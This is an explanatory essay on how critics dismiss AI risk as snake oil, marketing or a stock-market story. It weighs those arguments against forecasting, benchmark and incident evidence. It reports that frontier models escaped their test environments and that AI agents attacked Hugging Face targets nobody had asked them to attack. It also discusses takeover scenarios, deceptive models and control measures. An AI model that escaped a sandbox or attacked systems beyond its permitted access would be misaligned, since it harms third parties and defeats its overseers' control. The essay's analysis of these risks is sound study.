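# Dismissing AI Risk as Hype or as a Stock-Market Story

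## The two dismissals and who makes them

People dismiss warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) in two ways. Some call AI snake oil, or say that AI companies talk about catastrophe to advertise their products. Others treat AI as a stock-market story about how much money Nvidia and other chip companies make.

The fear that machines might escape human control is much older than the companies that now voice it. The mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that AI would eventually take control from people, and Norbert Wiener gave a similar warning less than a decade later, as the Associated Press recalls in ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). Chief executives now give such warnings about their own products, so it is natural to ask what they gain by it.

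Both dismissals start from something true. Companies sell AI products that don't work, and Nvidia investors have reason to care about its earnings. But a technology can be oversold, overpriced and dangerous at once, and evidence about one is often not evidence about the others.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* cites a survey that asked AI researchers about nearly the same thing, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The harm must be permanent, so a disaster that kills millions is not existential if humanity recovers. A future in which everyone survives but nobody can ever again change course would count.

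A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Two of the companies that build them, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), come up often.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. People worry that if each generation helps to build the next, progress could outrun anyone's ability to check what the new systems do. Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that this is starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic, which he runs, but according to the newsletter Big Technology, it is still a research goal and not an inevitability.

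### The warnings of September 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed, about a week apart, that their models had got out of test environments and into other organisations' computers. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. With these incidents already public, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and explained why on X.

Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge quantities of text. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* gives his statement at length. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, that both were racing towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), and that the people building it sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He anticipated the charge that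 this was a "marketing stunt" and denied it, saying that executives tone their fears down for the press and express them in private. He said many people at OpenAI kept building because they had not absorbed the stakes, while people at Anthropic had, but believed that nobody else would act responsibly and so they must get there first. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

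Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) identifies him as the company's alignment science lead; alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as their developers intend. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. The number spread more widely than the two qualifications he gave with it. He offered it as a personal opinion, and he thought the risk from present models was low. He was worried about what recursive self-improvement might produce.

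In his essay of 12 September, Amodei asked for a slower rate of improvement in AI, and said explicitly that this did not mean halting training. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. His second was the Hugging Face attack, in which a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) went after targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm with the same failings could take over the entire internet.

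Under Amodei's plan, each frontier company would first give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which Anthropic committed to do on its own. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress. Finally, governments would seek an agreement that included authoritarian states. Amodei also said that Anthropic's earlier efforts to publicise the risks had brought accusations of hype and regulatory capture.

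Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed the same day that the industry needed to pace the frontier, and promised to admit outside evaluators too. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI competes with both, wrote "Dario is right." The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* records that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed. Musk's reply proposed no policy, and Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* rightly counts neither man's reply as a full endorsement of the plan. On 13 September Altman disagreed with Amodei on one point, as he saw no need for companies to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before they began to work together.

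Alberto noted in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some readers saw the essay as a ploy ahead of Anthropic's IPO, while others saw it as a proposal that was nowhere near strong enough.

### Five claims, and what each would have to show

Critics of the warnings make at least five separate claims, often in the same breath.

The snake oil claim is that AI does not or cannot do what its sellers say. The phrase caught on through a talk that Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, gave at MIT in November 2019 (Hulette 2021, *How to Recognize AI Snake Oil*). Narayanan put the slides online on 19 November. According to Normal Tech's *Introducing the AI Snake Oil book project*, people downloaded them tens of thousands of times and viewed his tweets about them 2 million times.

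In *How to recognize AI snake oil*, Narayanan applied the phrase only to AI that predicts social outcomes, such as who will commit another crime or be good at a job. He saw genuine and rapid progress in perception, such as face recognition and turning speech into text, and imperfect but improving tools for automating judgement, such as catching spam or hate speech. His main evidence against predicting social outcomes was a contest in which 457 researchers tried to predict how children's lives would turn out. Given some 13,000 facts about each family, their best models hardly beat a simple formula that used four. He also cited COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. It was right 65% of the time using 137 inputs, while a formula that used only age and number of previous offences was right 67% of the time, a difference within the margin of error.

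The snake oil claim does not mean that AI is harmless. Bogus hiring software harms the applicants it rejects, and Narayanan worried about face recognition precisely because he expected it to become much more accurate. To use the snake oil claim against a particular danger, a critic would have to show that AI lacks the ability that would create the danger, and will continue to lack it. One tool's failure to predict job performance doesn't show whether another model can break into a server, and Narayanan does not claim that it does. When TIME asked him about existential risk, he said that AI could certainly pose one, but he objected to the probabilities people attach to it and the remedies they propose. He and Sayash Kapoor have since developed a broader view of AI as a normal technology that changes society gradually and stays under human control.

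The marketing claim is that companies warn of danger to make their products look powerful. Critics have in mind roughly the pitch that an AI that might kill everyone could also do a great deal for a customer's business. Michael Serazio (2026) makes a mild form of the claim in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, arguing that a warning of extinction can also serve as a sales pitch.

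Writers who make this claim often use the word criti-hype, which Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined in 2021. Vinsel meant criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype" (quoted in Belshaw, *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*). He was criticizing journalists and academics who accept a start-up's promises of extraordinary change but predict horrors instead of benefits. Yann LeCun (2023), one of the inventors of deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, recommended the piece in February 2023.

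Two open letters then changed who was doing the warning. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and Musk signed. In May the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman and Amodei both signed that one. From then on, some of the people selling AI were also warning about it, and people began to apply the word criti-hype to them too. But the accusation is different, because Vinsel thought critics were fooled by the industry's hype, whereas people who call the warnings marketing accuse executives of creating the hype themselves.

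Vinsel's charge also depends on the seller's claims being false. If a product can do what its seller says, a critic who repeats those claims is accurate.

Suppose the marketing claim is entirely correct. How much should it reassure anyone? A warning is evidence to the extent that it is likelier if the danger is real than if it isn't, and one can write this as a ratio:

P(warning | danger) / P(warning | no danger)

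A listener multiplies his prior odds of danger by this ratio. If companies would issue the same warning either way, the ratio is 1 and the warning doesn't change his odds. Someone who thought the chance of disaster was 1 in 20 before hearing from Amodei still thinks it is 1 in 20, and has to look at tests and incidents instead. A warning is a reason to feel safer only if the ratio is below 1. A critic would have to show that companies warn *more* when there is nothing to fear, which is much harder than showing that they have a profit motive.

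The regulatory capture claim is that companies warn of danger to obtain rules that burden their rivals. NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026) reports that Andrew Ng, founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI and co-founder of Coursera, made this claim in New Delhi in October 2026. He said a company that has spent billions of dollars training a model faces a huge competitive threat from anyone who publishes one free online, and so has an incentive to frighten governments into blocking free models.

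The charge of regulatory capture is a claim about the remedy. Rules on testing new medicines favour large drug companies, which can afford the trials, but that doesn't make untested medicines any safer. A critic who wanted to use the charge against the danger itself would have to show that the companies are asking for rules against a danger that doesn't exist, and the evidence for that would make the case on its own.

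The claim that talk of existential risk draws attention away from harms already happening is also little evidence of how large the risk is. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, argues in Prospect that those who write rules around "a future fantasy" lose sight of who holds power now. The harms his article lists include the theft of intellectual property, energy-hungry data centres and lost jobs. Researchers can measure whether worry about extinction crowds these harms out of newspapers and legislatures, but even if it does, that would not change the size of the risk.

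The last claim, market framing, is less an argument than a habit of treating AI mainly as a question of share prices, earnings and investment returns. The company at its centre is Nvidia, which sells graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which AI companies train and run large models, and controls the vast majority of that market. Programmers write for those chips with Nvidia's CUDA software, which makes switching to other chips costly. Nvidia's share price began to climb steeply in 2023, after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and it became the world's most valuable public company. Because nearly every large AI project buys from Nvidia, investors use it as a stand-in for the whole boom and judge from its results whether the spending is still on track, as Sharon Goldman (2026) explains in *With markets jittery after weeks of tech selloffs*.

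On 17 November 2026 Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October, 103% more than a year earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that data centres brought in $107.6 billion, about 93% of the total, and that the largest cloud companies alone spent $60.1 billion. These were the first results since Jensen Huang, who had led the company for decades, resigned as chief executive on 12 November over personal conduct, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026). The shares rose about 4% on the evening of the results.

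Nvidia's revenue doesn't measure how dangerous AI is. It reflects how many chips customers bought, and Nvidia earns the same whether those chips run a model that breaks into computers or one that writes birthday cards. Revenue is also an imperfect measure of demand for AI, because Amazon and Google now make their own chips, and Nvidia could lose sales to them even in a year when AI spread faster than ever. A share price is a forecast, so it might in principle reflect more than revenue does. But anyone who cites it as evidence against a danger would have to show that investors account for harms to people other than shareholders, and that they can tell when such harms are coming.

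### Who says what

Academic critics and campaigners on the left mostly combine the marketing and distraction claims. Richard Seymour does this in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), where he interprets the warnings as a message that the insiders' work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. In *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, Paris Marx (2026) argues that the companies' effect on the environment is the greater threat. The linguist Emily Bender complains in the Prospect article that journalists treat industry insiders as the only experts and label everyone else a sceptic.

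Others in this group are harder to place. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Gary Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of the industry's promises, calls the extinction scenarios absurd, yet he defended Coxon against smears and thought his posts useful for what they revealed about opinion inside the companies. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but rejects the idea that the companies in the race should oversee it.

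Rival executives have a different complaint. Ng says warnings about AI serve as both marketing and a means of regulatory capture, and he regards the Hugging Face attack as an engineering problem, like the faults that aircraft makers learned to find and fix. LeCun, who says he isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion, according to Astral Codex Ten. If a stake in the industry discredits a warning, it also discredits reassurance. Among investors, the venture capitalist David Sacks questioned Amodei's motives, but most are more concerned with whether the spending on data centres will be profitable. Among politicians, Senator Bernie Sanders took Coxon's side, while President Trump refused any slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins".

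The people who dismiss the warnings disagree about AI. Some think it is too weak to be frightening, while Trump thinks it is too valuable to slow down. His view that it decides which country comes out on top implies that it is powerful, which is half of Amodei's argument. They also disagree about remedies. Karpf and Ng both distrust the companies, but Karpf wants governments to restrain them, while Ng suspects that the companies want those restraints.

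The two dismissals also conflict. Ng says that talk of AI wiping out humanity persuades investors that the technology must be very powerful. If he is right, some of the money that AI companies raise and then spend on Nvidia's chips comes from investors fooled by a sales pitch, and Nvidia's results would then be poor evidence about AI. Anyone who trusts the market's judgement of AI has to assume that investors can see through the sales pitch.

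## The argument that AI is snake oil or ordinary technology

### What *AI Snake Oil* covers

Narayanan and Kapoor published their book *AI Snake Oil* in September 2024. In a June 2026 review for Jotwell, the legal scholar Paul Ohm calls it two books in one and says the title fits only the one about predictive AI, which Narayanan had already called snake oil in his 2019 talk. Sellers of predictive AI exaggerate, and the buyers tend to be struggling institutions whose purchasing staff have no technical training.

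The rest of the book is about generative AI, and Ohm thinks Narayanan and Kapoor expect a surprising amount of good from it. They worry about some of the harm chatbots do, but they don't seem to regard their makers as snake oil sellers. Ohm suspects that the publisher's marketing department insisted on the title.

Popular use of "snake oil" has become broader than the book's. Blix and Glimmer, in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, list it with bubble, con, scam and hoax among the names that critics now give to AI in general. Someone who knows only the title of Narayanan and Kapoor's book could easily believe that the two Princeton computer scientists have shown that chatbots don't work. They have since dropped the phrase from the name of their newsletter, which is now called AI as Normal Technology.

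The limit matters because predictive AI fails when it lacks information. No record of a family contains the accidents that will later happen to its children. But a flaw in a server already exists, and a program that looks for one can check whether it has succeeded.

### Bender and Hanna's broader charge

Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna extend the charge to chatbots. In *The AI Con* (2025), they treat "artificial intelligence" as a marketing term and argue that a chatbot strings likely words together without understanding them. They think people who promise a superintelligence and people who dread one make the same mistake about what these programs are. Blix and Glimmer credit them with the point that announcing a job will soon be automated is essentially advertising.

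Narayanan and Kapoor don't go nearly so far. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that set out their wider view, they accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They disagree with safety researchers about how quickly AI will change the world and how hard it will be to control, whereas Bender and Hanna deny that chatbots are a step towards any such technology. A model that did a month of a programmer's work unaided would therefore be awkward for Bender and Hanna but not for Narayanan and Kapoor, who already allow for sudden improvements in what AI can do.

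Even if Bender and Hanna are right that chatbots understand nothing, chatbots could still be dangerous. A chess program can beat a grandmaster without understanding chess as a grandmaster does, and a program that breaks into a server can do the same damage whether or not it understands what it is doing.

### Why an oversold product can still do harm

Epic, a company that sells software to hospitals, offered a tool to warn doctors of sepsis, the body's life-threatening reaction to an infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but Narayanan and Kapoor recount that in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they already suspect sepsis. In the tests, the tool therefore relied partly on what a doctor had already noticed, and that information was missing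 for new patients.

The tool was dangerous because it didn't work. A doctor who was reassured when it gave no warning was worse off than a doctor without it. The harm a product does depends on what people use it for and how it fails, and people often rely on it more when its seller exaggerates what it can do.

Blix and Glimmer extend this argument from the left. They agree that there is plenty of hype, but think that critics who focus on it are answering a technical question when the important ones are political. Their main example is the US State Department's "Catch and Revoke" programme, which uses AI to scan social media and cancel the visas of foreigners over their speech. It will certainly flag the wrong people, but if the aim is to deport more people and frighten the rest into silence, those mistakes serve it just as well as correct flags do. Similarly, they argue that an employer can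 use AI to hold down pay even if it does the job worse than the staff, just as cheap furniture took over much of the market even though it rarely survives a house move. In their view, exposing the hype mostly helps investors, who might otherwise lose money.

An error rate cannot establish the motives that Blix and Glimmer attribute to the State Department, though they point out that officials refused to correct mistakes once they knew of them. Their broader point holds even if they are wrong about the motives. However, it does not support warnings of extinction, as they also dismiss talk of language models plotting and scheming.

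Some dangers do require AI to be good at something, and here an oversold product might seem reassuring. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a gap between capability and reliability: a program can do a task sometimes, but not often enough for a business to depend on it. An airline can't use software that books the wrong flight nine times out of ten. An attacker can put up with a much worse record. If each attempt to break into a computer succeeds with probability p, and attempts are cheap and independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

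1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, ten independent attempts have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once, and 44 have a 99% chance. Real attempts are not fully independent, and failed ones can alert the defender. Still, a tool too unreliable for paying customers might work well for a criminal who can keep trying.

### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow change

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal technologies. They expect AI to transform the economy too, but over decades. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* objects that "normal" is the wrong word if they expect AI gradually to become able to replace people in much of what people do.

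They arrive at a timescale of decades by separating steps that people usually treat as one. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies build applications with it. People and firms then adopt those applications, which spread through the economy as habits, workplaces and laws adjust. A new method can arrive suddenly, but the later steps take time however good the method is.

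Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors had little effect on productivity figures. Factory owners who installed them gained little until they redesigned whole factories around the production line. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor thought generative AI was following a similar pattern. A survey had found that 40% of American adults used it in August 2024, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

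Narayanan and Kapoor expect even slower progress where mistakes can do serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, mastered chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through practice, but this took more than two decades because their developers had to limit how fast they expanded practice on real roads.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is the most detailed reply. The group is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI speeds up AI research until it far surpasses people. The paper says that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious adopters, but the boldest will set the pace of adoption. Hospitals may take years to buy a sepsis tool, but one study found that 76% of doctors already used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without any institution arranging it.

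That figure counts doctors who use it at all, so Narayanan and Kapoor's point about working hours is a fair answer. The reply's argument about who adopts AI is better. In its scenario, the adopters that matter most are the AI companies, the government and the armed forces. An AI company can use its newest model for research the day it is ready, without retraining a workforce or waiting for a regulator. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis. Electricity's slow spread is good evidence about the economy as a whole, but weak evidence about what could happen inside one company.

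Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take over AI research gradually, with no single moment at which recursive self-improvement arrives. The AI Futures Project agrees that there will be no such moment but replies that exponential growth is gradual too. In the essay *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens similarly objects that a change can come gradually and still be unlike any before it. If Amodei is right that recursive self-improvement is starting across the industry, the speed of invention matters much more than Narayanan and Kapoor allowed.

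Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will far surpass people who have AI to help them. They think that in many fields some error is unavoidable and people are already close to the limit. They predict that AI won't meaningfully beat trained people at forecasting world events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. oliviahelens compares this with chess, where Garry Kasparov championed human-computer teams, but the human stopped adding anything in about 2013. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the computer's advantage in chess to its speed. oliviahelens replies that speed wasn't what held people back in predicting the shapes of proteins, where accuracy had stalled at around 40% before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%.

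There is no general reason why the limit should be the best that people have managed so far. But oliviahelens goes too far in calling the persuasion prediction nearly falsified. The cited experiment found that GPT-4 usually out-argued people in debates when it had personal information about them, which is far from getting them to act against their own interests.

### Control that doesn't depend on a model's values

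Most safety researchers hope to give AI systems good aims, but Narayanan and Kapoor have a good reason to expect little protection from that. Suppose a criminal asks a model to write a persuasive email to an employee of a large company. The request doesn't show whether the email is for marketing or phishing, because only the criminal knows the rest of the plan. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put the main defences in email filters, browsers that block malicious sites and staff who can recognise phishing.

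Narayanan and Kapoor want to deal with accidents, and with AI that acts against its developers' wishes, using the methods engineers use for other hazardous systems. These include audits before release, monitoring afterwards, automatic shut-offs, and limiting the AI's access to what its task requires. They also expect organisations to trust AI with important decisions only after it has behaved well in less important ones. A well-known thought experiment imagines an AI that is told to make paperclips and takes over the world's resources to make them. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that if a robot stole paperclips because someone had asked for them quickly, its owners would shut it down and redesign it, so it would never gain that much control.

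An AI system might behave well only until it has power. "AI as Normal Technology" calls this a "mere engineering problem", though an important one. Developers already test for deception, and they can also examine a model's internal workings and use other AI to help.

The AI Futures Project agrees that such controls are valuable while AI is roughly as capable as people, but doubts that they will work for long once AI surpasses people. It contrasts espionage with ordinary computer security, which assumes an opponent with limited resources. The CIA presumably has excellent computer security and still has to worry that its own officers may be working for Russia. This objection depends on AI becoming far more capable than people, so it is unlikely to persuade anyone who shares Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts that this will happen.

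The break-in at Hugging Face is a more direct problem for Narayanan and Kapoor. They hold that risk arises mainly when people deploy AI, and they rely on testing to catch bad behaviour before then. But OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face while they were being tested. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that better isolation would have prevented the attack. Perhaps it would have, but then testing needs the kind of protection that they reserved mostly for deployment.

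Narayanan and Kapoor also don't expect companies to manage AI's risks without being pushed. "AI as Normal Technology" lists steamboats, mines, meatpacking and early aviation as industries where firms competed by neglecting safety, and says that such races stop once regulation makes firms bear the cost. Someone who cites the paper to argue that AI needs no regulation leaves out a large part of its case.

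### Misuse, and what slow adoption cannot prevent

The journalist Derek Thompson accepted their account of the economy but not their confidence about safety. Their answer, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), clarifies that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. The 40 years that factories took to adapt to electricity are therefore no reason to worry less about cyberattacks or biological weapons.

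Narayanan and Kapoor's case about misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. They cite fuzzers, programs that find flaws in software by feeding it large numbers of unusual inputs. Fuzzers have outperformed people at this for years and anyone can download them, yet they have helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders had deeper access to their own systems. oliviahelens considers biological weapons the most concrete catastrophic risk, because AI would only have to make them easier to design. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that an attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can act on those now, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

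Resilience, as they call this approach, means preparing society to withstand and recover from harm wherever it comes from. They prefer it to nonproliferation, which restricts who can have powerful AI. Since rivals can match the best models within months, restrictions gain little time and would have to become steadily harsher to gain more. Restrictions would also leave everyone dependent on a few companies' models, so one flaw could expose all their users at once.

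Much of this is persuasive, but Narayanan and Kapoor are *recommending* resilience, and they acknowledge that governments have mostly not provided it. They say that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk, that early internet worms completely upset the balance between attack and defence for a time, and that the US government's record on resilience is underwhelming. If AI is safe as long as governments build resilience, and they mostly haven't, the argument supports urgency more than calm.

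### Probabilities that nobody can check

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, consider three ways to justify a probability: similar past events, theory and personal judgement. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but no past event is similar enough to human extinction by AI. Astronomers can calculate the risk from large asteroids using physics and the record of small impacts, but there is no comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop, which leaves only personal judgement.

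Those judgements vary widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters, people trained in prediction, spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The most worried quarter of the experts said 12% or more, while the least worried quarter of the superforecasters gave figures at least a hundred times smaller.

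Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters' past results couldn't show whom to trust. In their example, forecaster F always reports the true probability of an event, while forecaster G does the same but never goes below a floor ε of 1%. G would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two disagree about only a fraction ε of events. Under the logarithmic score, which rewards a forecaster for having given a high probability to what actually happened, F's expected advantage is about ε on each of those events and about ε² averaged over all events.

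Individual scores vary by chance, with a variance of roughly 0.1, so an average over N forecasts fluctuates by about √(0.1/N). F's advantage shows only when that fluctuation is much smaller than ε², which takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ forecasts, or a hundred million. Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, it takes about 1/ε⁶, or a trillion, and nobody will ever make that many forecasts.

*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends probabilities partly because they reveal who is consistently right about AI progress. That is a good reason to forecast AI progress, but the example of F and G shows why we can learn so little about extinction risk from such a record. Data on harm from present systems wouldn't help much either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that extrapolating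 from the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low estimate, but one that applies only to today's technology.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not always apply their scepticism evenly. They argue that forecasters' success in other fields doesn't carry over to AI risk, but then say that if anyone's estimates deserve weight, it should be the superforecasters', because forecasters have outperformed specialists in other fields. They give several reasons why forecasters might exaggerate the risk and set aside the reasons why they might understate it, because, they say, people who want to restrict others' freedom bear the burden of proof. That may be a sound principle for a democracy, but it is not evidence that the risk is low. They also say that restricting AI development would probably *increase* existential risk. One reader commenting on the essay asked how they could be confident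 of that if the risk is so hard to estimate.

### Acting without a reliable number

A risk that nobody can quantify is not necessarily zero. Governments prepare for nuclear war even though forecasters disagree about how likely it is. The AI Futures Project cites two groups of skilled forecasters whose estimates of the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war differed tenfold. Narayanan and Kapoor say that nuclear war is different because its risk is certainly above zero, while further research might show that the risk of an AI takeover is nil. That is possible, but governments have to decide what to do before they know.

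The AI Futures Project recalls a debate that the economist Tyler Cowen described on 3 March 2020. One side saw COVID-19 cases growing exponentially and expected a pandemic. The other thought this prediction required too many unproven assumptions, and that the world usually changes slowly. One case in which the worriers were right doesn't prove that they usually are, and the AI Futures Project itself mentions the Halley's Comet scare of 1910, when they were wrong. It objects to people who are very uncertain whether something is safe but act as if they were sure it is.

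The fact that a risk can't be quantified doesn't mean it should override everything else. Some people argue that extinction would be so bad that even a tiny chance of it outweighs any other concern. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. They are right to distrust this reasoning, because it would justify almost any sacrifice to prevent almost any imaginable catastrophe.

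A rough estimate can be enough for some decisions. If a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L, it is worth taking when the probability of that loss is above C/L. If that threshold is 1 in 10,000, the precaution is worthwhile by both the median expert's estimate and the median superforecaster's, but if it is 1%, only the expert's estimate justifies it. The dispute over the numbers therefore matters mainly for expensive measures, such as halting AI development.

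Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar position without the arithmetic. They want policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if their own assumptions are wrong. They list early warning systems, mandatory incident reporting and whistleblower protection, all of which people who fear extinction can also support.

One item on their list fails that test. They favour letting companies publish powerful models for anyone to download, while admitting this could make a superintelligence harder to control. They advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course, but nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it.

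## Test results, incidents and business returns

People usually check whether AI does what its sellers claim by looking at test scores, accidents or profits. A test score shows what a model can do when somebody has set the task up well. An accident shows what it does without being asked. Profits show whether customers have found a way to make money from it, which can take years even if the model is excellent.

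### From minutes to a working week

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task can be before a model starts to fail. It pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It then gives a model the same tasks and fits a curve to the results, roughly

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, k controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h, which METR calls the 50% time horizon, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that h measures how difficult a task is, not how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish several times faster than people.

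METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4 (released in March 2023), 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A later correction lowered the recent figures by up to a fifth. The horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reports METR's results from a new set of tasks, some of them much longer. The newest models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information and gives a doubling time of 3.6 months.

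ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles that come without instructions, and people can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%. The foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a score of 30% for Claude Opus 5 in July, and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), also from the foundation, reported 62.7% for OpenAI's newest model in September.

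FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems collected by the research group Epoch AI. In July 2025 the best model solved about 5% of them. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the test in September 2026 and then solved the last problem no AI had solved. Epoch declared the test saturated, meaning it can no longer be used to distinguish between the best models.

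In November, the newsletter writer thezvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. Anthropic reportedly used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. If the report is accurate, the result matters more than any benchmark score, because mathematicians had failed to prove the hypothesis for more than 160 years. They would still have to confirm that the statement checked in Lean is the Riemann Hypothesis.

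### Broken tests and uncertain numbers

All of these series have flaws. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In February 2026 OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Faulty checks lower a model's score and having seen the problems raises it, so we can't tell whether a flawed test understates or overstates a model's ability without examining it.

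Scores also depend on the software around the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the foundation's standard set-up and, on the same day, 99.9% with a set-up that used OpenAI's own features for managing what information stays available to the model. The lower score is better for comparing models from different companies, but the higher one is more relevant to what a skilled attacker could do with the model, since an attacker would choose whatever set-up works best.

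METR's time horizon estimates are least certain for the longest tasks. Of the 31 tasks in its January set that take a person eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and estimated how long the other 26 would take. Changing the set of tasks alone raised GPT-5's time horizon by 55% and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%. METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval for that estimate as 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

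Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes the more basic objection that no measure of AI capability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement, as degrees Celsius do for temperature. Without such units, one cannot say that AI is improving exponentially or slowing down. A doubling from four hours to eight may be a larger or smaller advance than one from four minutes to eight.

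That is a good reason to distrust precise claims about the speed of progress, but not to doubt that there has been progress. Even the low end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is about 90 times the estimate for GPT-4.

### Reliability

In February 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor's group at Princeton announced a way to measure the reliability of AI agents, which such scores leave out. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on general assistant tasks and simulated customer service for an airline. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, made some tools fail, and asked the agents how confident they were in their work.

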